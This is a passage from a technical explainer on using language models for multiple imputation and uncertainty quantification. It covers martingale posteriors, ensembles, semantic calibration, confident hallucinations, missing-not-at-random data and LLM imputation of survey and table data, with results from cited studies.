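Separate draws also cannot show whether more data would reduce a model's uncertainty. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) compares a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same, unknown side. The next toss has a 50% chance of heads in both cases, but seeing one real toss tells you how every later toss will land only for the second coin. A hundred separate predictions of the next toss look the same for both coins. Sequences of predicted tosses differ, because they are mixed for the fair coin and all heads or all tails for the other.

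The difference matters for decisions. A news site choosing which article to recommend gains from showing an unfamiliar one if readers' reactions would reveal how popular it is. Cai and colleagues show that programs that consider only the next reaction can keep making avoidable mistakes at a steady rate and eventually do worse than simple methods that use no large model.

### Generating the missing data one item at a time

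Statisticians have turned this idea into a general method of measuring uncertainty. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from the observation that an analyst who had seen the entire population would know the estimand exactly. Uncertainty about it is therefore uncertainty about the observations still missing. Their procedure, *predictive resampling*, works as follows:

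1. Draw the next observation from the predictive distribution, given the data so far.
2. Add the draw to the data and update the predictive distribution.
3. Repeat until the imputed population is very large, and calculate the estimand from it.
4. Return to the real data and do the whole thing again many times.

The distribution of the resulting estimates is the *martingale posterior*. In one example, Fong and colleagues took ten observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Standard Bayesian analysis gave a posterior for the unknown mean centered at 1.84, with a standard deviation of 0.30. They then imputed 1,000 more observations one at a time, and the averages from many such runs closely matched that posterior. If the predictive distribution had stayed fixed, the average of the 1,000 draws would have had a standard deviation of only 0.03.

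The method works only if imputed observations do not shift the predictions systematically. If Pᵢ(y) is the predictive distribution after i observations, the condition is

E[Pᵢ(y) | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁] = Pᵢ₋₁(y).

A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. The coin formula has this property. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 1/2. After an imputed head it is 3/5, and after an imputed tail it is 2/5, so the average is still 1/2. An imputed toss contains no information about the real coin, so it should not change the prediction on average. Every exchangeable model has this property, but so do some models that are not exchangeable.

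Language models generate text one item at a time, so they can carry out the procedure without modification. The results are meaningful only if the models' predictions form a martingale.

### Tests of the martingale condition

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One motive was the use of imputation in trials. A company with results for 50 of its 100 patients might ask a language model to fill in the rest many times to help it decide whether to stop early. If the predictions are not a martingale, the answer can depend on which patient's missing result the model fills in first.

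In the simplest test, Falck and colleagues gave the models 50 results from a coin with a 30, 50 or 70% chance of heads, had them continue the sequence, and compared the continuations with those of a standard Bayesian model. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more of them drifted outside it. Small errors accumulate in long sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, it has a 63% chance of at least one error within 100 steps.

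The models did worse on other data. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the condition when continuing a list of normally distributed numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it when the data were short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on coins.

They also checked whether uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank at the Bayesian rate as the models saw more tosses. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. They conclude that language models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

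Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the exact condition fails but ask how much this worsens predictions. They gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 binary results and measured how far the next-item probabilities were from the ideal Bayesian ones. After a small adjustment that kept probabilities away from 0, the loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter one. These losses are small compared with the 1-bit loss from giving each side of a fair coin a probability of one half.

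Their comparison with a fixed-parameter method bears on the objection about fixed weights. That method estimates each symbol's frequency from the examples and treats the estimate as the truth, like an analyst who never redraws the regression line. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially with few examples. After seeing a single symbol, the fixed-parameter method gives every other symbol a probability of 0, whereas the models still gave some probability to symbols they had not yet seen. This supports the reply for one-step predictions in simple, artificial tasks, but it doesn't show that long imputed sequences have the right spread.

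Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested a setting closer to ordinary use. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write a sequence of answers to the same multiple-choice question, so that each answer could depend on the earlier ones. The average probabilities of the options drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five separately sampled answers in the prompt greatly reduced the drift. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, stable averages are necessary for a martingale but not sufficient.

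It is also unclear what such a sequence should look like when a question has only one right answer, such as a painter's birth year. If the model first answers 1460 and treats that as a fact, every later answer should also be 1460, but if it treats its answers as separate guesses, they should keep varying. Both sequences can be martingales, so the martingale property alone does not show that the spread of the answers measures uncertainty about the birth year.

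### A variance formula for fixed parameters

Even if the weights do correspond to the regression line, the draws might still be usable. *Maximum Likelihood Multiple Imputation* (von Hippel and Bartlett, 2021) shows that imputation with fixed parameters can give valid intervals if the analyst replaces Rubin's variance formula. Like Knottnerus's correction for single imputation, this approach changes the variance formula and keeps the imputed values.

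With fixed parameters, B estimates a smaller quantity than Rubin's formula assumes. Von Hippel and Bartlett use it to estimate the share of information that is missing,

γ = B/U,

and then calculate the total variance as

T = U/(1 − γ) + B/m.

In the example of the 100 measurements, B is 0.30 and U is 1.00, so γ is 0.30. With very many copies, T is 1.00/0.70 = 1.43, the correct value. Ten copies give 1.46, slightly less than the 1.47 from proper imputation, because the fixed mean adds no noise. Fixed-parameter imputation is also faster because the software estimates the parameters only once.

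The formula needs several things that repeated sampling doesn't provide. The fixed parameters must be the best estimates from the observed data, and the imputation and analysis models must be correct and compatible with each other. The formula also needs the within variance U. For the painter's age, U is 0, so calculating γ would mean dividing by zero. Even in ordinary data, the method becomes unreliable when most of the information is missing. Von Hippel and Bartlett calculate that 2 imputations are enough to avoid serious bias when 30% of the information is missing, but about 20 are needed at 70% and 300 at 90%.

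They also offer a version that works even when the models are incompatible or incorrect. The analyst resamples the data, refits the imputation model to each resampled dataset, and imputes each dataset twice. For a language model, this would mean resampling the training text and retraining the model each time, which would be extremely expensive. Using several existing models is a cheaper approximation.

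### Disagreement between models

The museum could imitate the redrawing of the regression line with an *ensemble*, a group of models that answer the same question. It would pick a model at random, use it to fill every gap in one completed copy, and pick again for the next copy. The differences between copies would then include differences between models.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether other models reveal errors that one model's samples miss. They used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. For each question, they measured how much a model's answers differed in meaning from one another and how much they differed from the other models' answers. They treated the second measure as total uncertainty and subtracted the first from it to estimate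 epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose one model always gives 1931 as the sculptor's birth year. Of four other models, two also always give 1931, one always gives 1928, and one always gives 1935. If any two different years count as completely dissimilar, the disagreement among the first model's own answers is 0, and its average disagreement with the other models is 0.5. Sampling only the first model, however many times, would not reveal that other models give different years.

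The comparison used ten answers in total, either all from one model or two from each of five. Total uncertainty identified wrong answers better on average in all ten tasks, which ranged from trivia to translation and summaries. The largest gain in AUROC was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers whose samples agreed most, the wrong ones disagreed with other models clearly more than the right ones did.

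Disagreement between models was often a poor guide on its own. On TriviaQA, the average error rate across different levels of abstention was 0.343 when Hamidieh and colleagues ranked answers by disagreement between models, 0.254 when they used disagreement among one model's own answers, and 0.208 when they used the total. Models also disagree when several answers are correct, as with summaries, or when one has information the others lack.

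The models in these ensembles are not random draws from a posterior distribution, because their developers chose the training text and methods deliberately and nobody knows each model's prior probability. An ensemble adds some of the variation that repeated sampling of one model lacks, but not necessarily the right amount.

### How much can an ensemble reveal?

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divided a model's epistemic uncertainty into a part visible as disagreement within an ensemble and a part that is not. They measured both with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and the rest is epistemic if the model is calibrated.

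Suppose the lost birth record would show that the painter was born in Siena. One model gives Siena a probability of 0.8 and Pisa 0.2, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Their losses are 0.22 and 0.92, for an average of 0.57. Averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the result gives Siena 0.62, which has a loss of 0.48. The improvement of 0.09 is the visible part of the average loss, and the remaining 0.48 is invisible. If both models had given Siena 0.57, the average loss would have been almost the same, but none of it would have been visible.

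Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how the two parts shrink as models grow. In the publicly available model families they studied, the visible part was inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power between 0.12 and 0.20. The invisible part fell faster, with powers between 0.24 and 0.33. For pairs of Qwen models, ten times as many parameters reduces the visible part by 24% and the invisible part by 47%. Ensembles should therefore reveal a larger share of the uncertainty as models grow. That share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text itself is.

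At larger sizes, disagreement between models predicted where a model's epistemic loss was high better than the entropy of a single model's predictions did. Sampling one model many times can estimate only that model's entropy.

The models in an ensemble need separate training histories to disagree as much as they should. In small models trained for the study, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues let two models share a fraction f of their training before continuing separately. The share of the disagreement that this removed was approximately

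0.857 × f^0.445.

Sharing the first eighth of training removed about 34% of the disagreement, and sharing the first half removed about 63%. Disagreement fell further when the separate training used LoRA, which adjusts only small added components. Among models that split off after five eighths of their training, LoRA left a quarter to half as much disagreement as full training from the same point. Two assistants developed from the same base model share most of their training, so their agreement is probably weak evidence that an answer is right.

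Independent training does not remove the invisible part, which includes errors that all the models share. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives a similar division for a class of loss functions. The expected risk is the sum of an aleatoric part, an epistemic part that measures disagreement between models, and a bias that measures how far their combined prediction is from the truth. An analyst can calculate the first two from the models alone, but the bias depends on the true distribution. The museum could estimate the bias only by testing the models on painters whose birthplaces are documented.

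## Why can every sample agree on a false answer?

Multiple imputation measures how much the results vary across repeated draws from the imputation model, not whether that model is right. Suppose the painter was born in 1445, but the museum's language model gives 1460 a probability of 0.99. Ten samples will then all agree on 1460 about 90% of the time. When they do, the between variance will be 0, the pooled answer will be 15 years off, and further samples will only repeat the error. In Van Buuren's experiment, the model gave the same wrong answer ten times on 10.2% of the questions once the passage was removed.

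Agreement among samples is therefore only as informative as the model's probabilities are accurate, so we first need to establish when a language model's vote shares are calibrated.

### Measuring semantic calibration

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple measured this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. For each question, they put five worked examples in the prompt and drew 50 answers at temperature 1. A program then grouped the answers that meant the same, using a second language model where matching the text was not enough. They call the largest group's vote share the *semantic confidence*. A model is *semantically calibrated* if the winning answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has 70% of the samples, and likewise for every other share.

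Nakkiran and colleagues measure calibration error as roughly the average gap between vote share and accuracy, smoothed over neighbouring shares. A model whose most common answer always has 90% of the samples but is right on only 60% of the questions has an error of 0.3. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four sets: school mathematics, competition mathematics, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

### Why next-token training should produce it

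Suppose a base model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 on many questions and is right on 60% of them. A simple change would improve its predictions. Whenever the leading answer has a probability of 0.7, the model could lower the probability of every wording of that answer until they add up to 0.6. The part of the log loss that depends on the choice between the leading answer and all others would fall from

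−(0.6 log 0.7 + 0.4 log 0.3) = 0.696

to

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) = 0.673.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in the leading answer would lower its loss. The first stage of training only reduces log loss, so it should already have made such an easy improvement.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds every such adjustment. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the change over the tokens. To multiply the odds of the leading answer by k, it must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

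1 + (k − 1)g

and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The quantity g is the probability that the answer will end up in the leading group if that token comes next. In the example, k is 0.64. A token that commits the model to the leading answer has a g of 1, so its probability shrinks by that factor, while a token that rules the answer out keeps its weight.

The model can do this only if it can estimate g from the first token on. It must be able to predict its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. That is easy for the capital of France and hard for a problem that takes twenty lines of working. To test the idea, Nakkiran and colleagues added a small trainable component to Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. On school mathematics, the models and answer styles for which the component predicted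 well also had small calibration errors. In most of the cases where it predicted badly, the model reasoned before answering.

### What reasoning and post-training do to the spread

The results for competition mathematics show the pattern for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Model | Base, answering directly | Base, reasoning first | Post-trained, all answer styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.10–0.94 |
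| Qwen3-8B | 0.02–0.03 | 0.20 | 0.13–0.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.02–0.03 | 0.20 | 0.15–0.95 |

Among base models that answered directly, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. A weak model can therefore be a good imputation model. Many of its answers are wrong, but they differ from one another about as often as they should.

When base models reasoned before answering school mathematics questions, the most common answer was almost always right, but the vote was often far from unanimous. This underconfidence is like an interval that is too wide, which is much less dangerous here than one that is too narrow.

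The post-trained models were more often overconfident. An error of 0.95 is possible only if nearly all samples agree on nearly every question and the agreed answer is nearly always wrong. Errors that large may not occur in ordinary use, because in the experiment models that had learned to reason first had to answer competition problems immediately.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared a Mistral base model with two post-trained versions of it. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, left calibration fairly close to that of the base model. Adding direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, made calibration much worse. Unlike DPO, supervised fine-tuning still minimises log loss, which is lowest when probabilities match frequencies.

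Rewards for correct answers have the same weakness. Like the quiz contestant, a model gets more reward by always answering 1460 than by sampling from the painter's table, even if the table's probabilities are right. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of 1460 towards 1, and the samples come to agree without any new information about the painter. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues note more generally that such a reward doesn't depend on confidence and so doesn't penalise confident errors. They propose a reward that takes the meaning of answers into account.

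### Temperature

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, where samples follow the model's own probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes a calibrated model overconfident without changing what it has learned.

Raising the temperature can correct a model's overconfidence. *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling* evaluates several ways of adjusting the temperature for question answering and calls the approach simple yet effective. It improves calibration on average but doesn't distinguish false answers from true ones. If an answer has a probability of 0.99 and its only rival has 0.01, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the chance that ten samples all give that answer from 90% to 38%, whether the answer is true or false.

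Pawar and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one meaning group dropped from 0.89 to 0.79 as the temperature rose. A detector that combined meaning groups with token probabilities improved from an AUROC of 0.634 at temperature 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. On AmbigQA, where many questions have several valid answers, the same detector's AUROC fell from 0.700 to 0.461, worse than chance. The extra valid answers presumably caused much of the added variation there.

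### Restoring the spread by fine-tuning

Another approach is to fine-tune the model to give more diverse answers. Li and colleagues, who tried this, first ran a pilot study of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. On SQuAD questions, about 12% of the model's fabricated answers were identical in all ten samples, so no measure of disagreement could flag them.

They then trained models to vary their answers, using two methods:

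- In supervised fine-tuning, they paired each question with several differently worded versions of the correct answer.
- In DPO, they taught the model to prefer a list of varied wordings to a list of near-copies.

Neither method shows the model a false answer. According to their analysis, the training made the wording of answers more varied on all questions, but made their meaning more varied mainly on questions the model got wrong. A plausible reason is that a model can reword a well-learned fact without changing its meaning, but has little to keep a fabricated answer consistent.

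The table averages their AUROCs for semantic entropy over TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning, one answer per question | Varied wordings, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

About half of the average improvement also appears with ordinary fine-tuning on single answers, so training for variety accounts for only the other half. AUROC depends only on how the questions rank, so it doesn't show whether the new vote shares match the chances of being right, and there is no particular reason why they should. The same objection applies to widening the noise in an imputation model until the intervals look reasonable.

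### How often do fabricated answers agree?

Pawar and colleagues give the broadest count. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters on seven data sets, usually with ten samples per question at temperature 1. They counted a model as certain when all its samples fell into one meaning group, which makes the semantic entropy 0. Among questions with a fabricated answer, the models were certain on 39% in AmbigQA and 99% in a set of financial summaries.

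The upper figure probably overstates the agreement, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a similarity threshold, and the financial texts contained deliberately similar company names and figures. One fabricated answer elsewhere in the study differed from the correct date, 15 December 2022, only in the year. Two samples that disagreed on such a detail could easily have been grouped together.

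Even a correct count of how many errors are unanimous is easy to mistake for the risk that a unanimous answer is wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 1,000 questions. That answer is wrong on 100 of them, and on about 35 of those all ten samples agree on it. About a third of the errors therefore go unnoticed even though the model's probabilities are correct. But all ten samples also agree on about 314 correct answers, so a reader who sees ten identical answers runs a 10% risk of error, as the model's probability implies. Agreement is misleading only when the risk is higher than the model's probability implies. In van Buuren's experiment, among questions that the model always answered correctly with the passage, 43% of its unanimous answers without the passage were wrong.

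Token probabilities can reveal some errors that all the samples share. Pawar and colleagues scored each question by the entropy of the next-token probabilities and by how much the average token probability varied between samples. Among questions whose samples all fell into one meaning group, the typical score was higher for fabricated answers than for correct ones on six of the seven data sets. But 21 to 56% of these fabricated answers, depending on the data set, scored below the median correct answer, so they looked certain by both measures.

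### Errors on facts the model has learned

A confident error could come from ignorance or from training text that contains the wrong fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors that neither explains. They tested base and post-trained versions of Mistral (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

A fact counted as known if the model answered correctly six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. The tests then changed the prompt but kept the question the same. Llama 3.1 answered "polar bear" when asked for the national animal of Greenland, but "Arctic fox" when the prompt also asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. Across the main tests on base models, the models got between 4 and 14% of the known facts wrong under a new prompt.

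To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues tried *steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state to push it towards truthful answers. Steering corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on known facts in TriviaQA but only 5 to 7% of the errors on unknown ones.

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. Between 9 and 43% of the errors on known facts counted as certain, depending on the model, data and measure. For the Mistral base model on Natural Questions, about 40% of these errors counted as certain by either measure of token probability, and 20% by semantic entropy.

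"Certain" is relative in this experiment. Simhi and colleagues set each threshold where it best separated correct answers from errors, so unless the measure is perfect, some errors will count as certain. The 9 to 43% is best read as the share of errors that a well-chosen threshold would miss, and many of them may have had probabilities well below 1. Post-training seems to raise those probabilities. About a fifth of the Mistral base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the post-trained version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

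The certain errors also recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of certain errors under different natural-sounding prompts. For the Mistral base model on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 41%, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Different models seldom failed on the same known facts, which is one reason an ensemble can help with this kind of error.

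### Varying the question

Repeated sampling uses the same weights and the same wording of the question each time. If an error depends on the wording, ten samples may all repeat it, while a rephrased question may get the right answer.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort errors by this test. They put questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA to Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion), with 30 paraphrases of each question, several versions of the instructions and five decoding settings. If any variant produces the correct answer, they call the original error a *semantic illusion*. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a *confabulation*. If none does but at least one answer expresses doubt, they count the case as expressed uncertainty, not as a hallucination. They judge certainty by wording, so an answer counts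 as confident if it contains no admission of doubt.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" almost in reverse, for arbitrary errors, where another sample may well give a different answer. The two definitions overlap. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday were arbitrary, but if no rephrasing elicits the true date, Kim and colleagues would also call them a confabulation. A model can be wrong under every wording and still give a different wrong answer each time, so Kim and colleagues' label doesn't by itself imply that the samples agree.

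With ten paraphrases per question, the errors divided as follows.

| Instructions | No variant correct, no doubt expressed | Some variant correct | No variant correct, some doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| One version allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Most wrong answers therefore concerned facts that the model could produce when the question was worded differently. But one correct variant was enough to put a question in this group, and for the typical question in it, Gemma answered only 17% of the variants correctly and Llama 13%. So a vote over paraphrases would usually still return a false answer. Paraphrases are more useful for showing disagreement between answers, as the draws do in multiple imputation.

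The second row shows that allowing "I don't know" in one set of instructions moved nearly all of the persistent errors to the last column. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, 50% of the persistent errors that remained, compared with 36% of the errors that some variant corrected. However, the detectors differed widely, and the remaining persistent errors were only 4% of the total. Detectors that used the model's internal state did best on persistent errors, and those that used doubt expressed in the answer's wording did worst.

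### Facts that are missing because of their value

Rephrasing the question or asking a second model can expose errors that depend on one prompt or one set of weights. Neither is likely to expose errors that come from the training text, because the answers still draw on much the same text. Statisticians face a similar problem when the observed data are a biased guide to the missing data.

Values are *missing at random* if, among records that agree in everything observed, the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the missing value. If younger people skip an income question more often and everyone has given an age, an analyst can fill each gap from respondents of the same age. Values are *missing not at random* if the chance of a gap still depends on the value itself, for instance because people with high incomes refuse to reveal them whatever their age. Imputations based on the people who answered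 are then too low in every completed copy.

Suppose the 70 observed measurements in the earlier example average 50 and the 30 missing ones would have averaged 60. The estimand is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 = 53. Multiple imputation from the observed values gives about 50 with a standard error of 1.20, so the nominal 95% interval covers the estimand only about 30% of the time. The between-imputation variance is the same as if the values were missing at random, and nothing in the output indicates a problem.

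Facts can be missing from training text for the same reason. Journals publish successful drug trials more readily than failed ones, so a model asked about an unpublished trial will tend to describe it as successful. The museum's painters could be another case. Suppose half of 100 painters won their first large commission before age 25, and biographers liked to record the ages of the young ones.

| Age at first commission | Age recorded | Age not recorded |
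|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 40 | 10 |
| 25 or over | 10 | 40 |

A model that has learned these records perfectly will give "under 25" a probability of 0.8, because 40 of the 50 recorded painters were that young. For a painter whose age nobody recorded, the right probability is 0.2. Resampling, rephrasing the question and asking other models trained on the same biographies will all favour the wrong age group.

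A calibration test wouldn't reveal the error either. The tester can only mark answers about painters whose ages are on record, and for those painters 0.8 is correct. The same limit applies to the small calibration errors that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models, since every question in their four sets has a known answer, and fabrication matters most for questions without one.

Widespread misconceptions are a related but separate problem. The training text contains a value, but often the false one. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect their theory to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because its answers differ systematically from what people usually write.

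### Shifting the imputations

The observed data can't show whether values are missing not at random, because checking would require the missing values. Statisticians therefore ask how wrong the imputations would have to be to change the conclusion. In a common form of this *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst imputes as usual, adds a fixed amount δ to every imputed value, and repeats the analysis for a range of δ. The results for the 100 measurements are as follows.

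| Shift δ | Pooled mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 47.7–52.3 |
| 5 | 51.5 | 49.1–53.9 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 50.5–55.5 |

The claim that the mean is below 54 holds until the missing values exceed the observed ones by a little more than 5 on average. Judging whether a difference of that size is plausible requires knowing why the values are missing.

The museum could do the same with a birth year. It would replace 1460 with 1455, then 1450 and so on, and have the model rewrite the rest of the report each time. If only a 20-year-old counts as a prodigy, the claim that the painter was one disappears at the first step. The statement that the painter had a large commission in 1480 stays in every version because it is based on the contract. This check doesn't use the model's probabilities, so it works even when every sample gives 1460.

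For an answer without a numerical scale, such as a birthplace or an age group, the analyst could shift the odds instead. The model's odds for "under 25" are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so the conclusion that the painter was probably under 25 holds unless the analyst divides the odds by more than 4. In the example, biographers' preferences justify dividing them by 16, which gives the correct probability of 0.2. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same operation on the probabilities in their proof, except that the factor comes from training rather than from the analyst.

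The calculation needs a starting probability, and samples that all agree don't give a precise one. Ten identical answers are compatible with a probability as low as 0.74 (odds of about 3 to 1) and with odds of 10,000 to 1. If the developer reveals token probabilities, they would narrow this range.

Changing the prompt is a weaker substitute. The museum could tell the model to assume that undocumented painters started later than documented ones, and the answers would probably change. But nobody would know how much the instruction had shifted the distribution, so there would be no δ to judge as plausible or not.

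The best way to estimate the size of the shift is to use evidence from outside the model. Survey statisticians sometimes follow up with a small sample of nonrespondents and compare their answers with the imputations. The museum could search baptismal registers for a dozen painters whose birth dates no biographer recorded and compare what it finds with the dates the model filled in.

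## What happens when language models fill gaps in real data sets?

Researchers can run a check like the museum's search of the baptismal registers on a much larger scale with survey answers and table cells, because they can hide values they already have. A language model that fills in the hidden cells is literally doing imputation.

### Testing imputations against hidden values

To test an imputation method, a researcher starts with complete data, calculates the estimand, such as a slope, and then hides some of the values. The method fills them in several times, and the researcher pools the results with Rubin's rules. Coverage is how often, over many runs, the 95% interval contains the true slope. *How to evaluate imputation methods*, another section of van Buuren's textbook, treats coverage below 90% as a sign of poor quality. It also measures bias, which is how far the average estimate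 is from the truth, and the average width of the intervals. A method can reach 99% coverage by making its intervals very wide, so a narrower interval is better only if coverage is adequate.

In the textbook's example, a variable y depends on x with a slope of 1, and about half of the 50 values of x are missing at random. Over 1,000 runs, regression imputation gives an average slope of 1.34, and only 36% of its intervals contain the true slope. Adding noise to the predictions brings the average slope to 0.995 and coverage to 92.5%.

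Coverage can be low because intervals are too narrow or because estimates are biased. A nominal 95% interval covers the truth only 83% of the time if it is 30% too narrow, or if it has the right width but the estimates are biased by one standard error. Draws with more spread correct the narrowness but not the bias. Measuring the accuracy of single filled-in values detects neither problem, which is why regression imputation could come closest to the true values in the earlier comparison.

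### Accuracy on table cells

Many studies of language models nevertheless score only individual cells. In *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with six other methods on 29 tables. Twenty were public data sets on subjects such as heart disease and credit approval, and the researchers generated the other nine. They hid 5, 10 or 20% of the values in three ways: completely at random, depending on another variable, or more often when the value itself was high. They gave the model 40 rows and 10 columns in each prompt and told it to return the completed table without running code or adding an explanation. They set the temperature to 0.1, so the answers were nearly deterministic.

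Error was the root mean square difference between the filled-in and hidden values, divided by the variable's range. On the public tables, with 20% of values hidden completely at random, the average error was 0.185 for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 0.188 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 0.242 for missForest, which predicts each gap with many decision trees, and 0.292 for MICE, a standard imputation program that fills one variable at a time. On the generated tables, MICE had the lowest error when values were missing completely at random, at 0.169, compared with 0.208 for Gemini and 0.225 for Claude.

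Mangussi and colleagues conclude that the language models benefit from knowledge acquired in training. They had asked Gemini to suggest the public data sets because it would probably know them, so the models may have remembered some of the hidden values. The models may also have applied general medical or financial knowledge. Neither would help with the generated columns, which have no real-world meaning. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the two explanations, and only general knowledge would help with a hospital's unpublished records.

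The study also reports how often the models "hallucinated", meaning that they failed three times to return a valid table, for example because a column was missing or a cell was still empty. The program then filled the gaps with averages. This happened in 14.94% of cases for GPT-4.1 Nano, 1.85% for Mistral's Devstral 2 and never for the other three models. The rate includes only failures to follow the format, so it misses fabrications such as a plausible but wrong blood-pressure reading in a correctly formatted table. Mangussi and colleagues filled each gap once and calculated no intervals, so their results describe single imputation, scored by a measure that favours the best guess.

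The average error across all respondents can also be close to zero when the errors for particular groups are large. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill gaps in a survey of Florida residents about Hurricane Milton. In one test, they hid answers about hurricane preparation more often for people with low incomes and for minorities, and showed the model five randomly chosen respondents as examples. The average error was almost zero, but on a five-point scale, the filled-in answers were 0.34 points too high for less vulnerable respondents and 0.41 points too low for the most vulnerable. A comparison of the two groups' filled-in answers would therefore be off by 0.75 points.

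### Half a survey question, filled by a language model

*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of intervals so far. The researchers imputed more than 5 million answers, mostly from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and the rest from two German election surveys and a US health survey. The main comparison covers 140 opinion questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and the family. For each question, the researchers sampled 500 people who had answered it and hid half of the answers. The choice of which answers to hide was either completely random or depended on political ideology or on the answer itself.

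The estimand was the slope of political ideology on the answer. Both variables were standardised, so the slope in the full pool of respondents equals their correlation. The researchers deliberately chose questions for which dropping incomplete respondents distorts the slope most when the gaps depend on the answer.

To fill one gap, the method works as follows:

1. A program writes each respondent's characteristics as text, such as age, religion, party and ideology, and converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
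2. It finds the 10 or 100 respondents with the most similar lists among those whose answer is known, and puts their characteristics and answers in the prompt.
3. The language model, running at temperature 1, returns a probability for every answer option.
4. The program draws the missing answer from those probabilities.

The program repeats the draw to create five completed data sets and pools them with Rubin's rules. Qwen3-30B generates new probabilities for each data set. The larger gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, generates them only once to save computation, so the program draws all five answers from the same distribution.

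Holtdirk and colleagues compared this with MICE, set to use predictive mean matching, and with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on tables instead of text. Each cell below gives the median error of the slope, the median width of the interval and the coverage.

| Method | Missing completely at random | Depending on ideology | Depending on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding incomplete respondents | 0.040, 0.231, 96% | 0.046, 0.213, 91% | 0.062, 0.254, 89% |
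| MICE | 0.038, 0.232, 96% | 0.047, 0.272, 95% | 0.052, 0.266, 88% |
| TabPFN | 0.039, 0.210, 94% | 0.041, 0.218, 89% | 0.047, 0.232, 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 0.035, 0.194, 91% | 0.044, 0.199, 88% | 0.048, 0.223, 88% |
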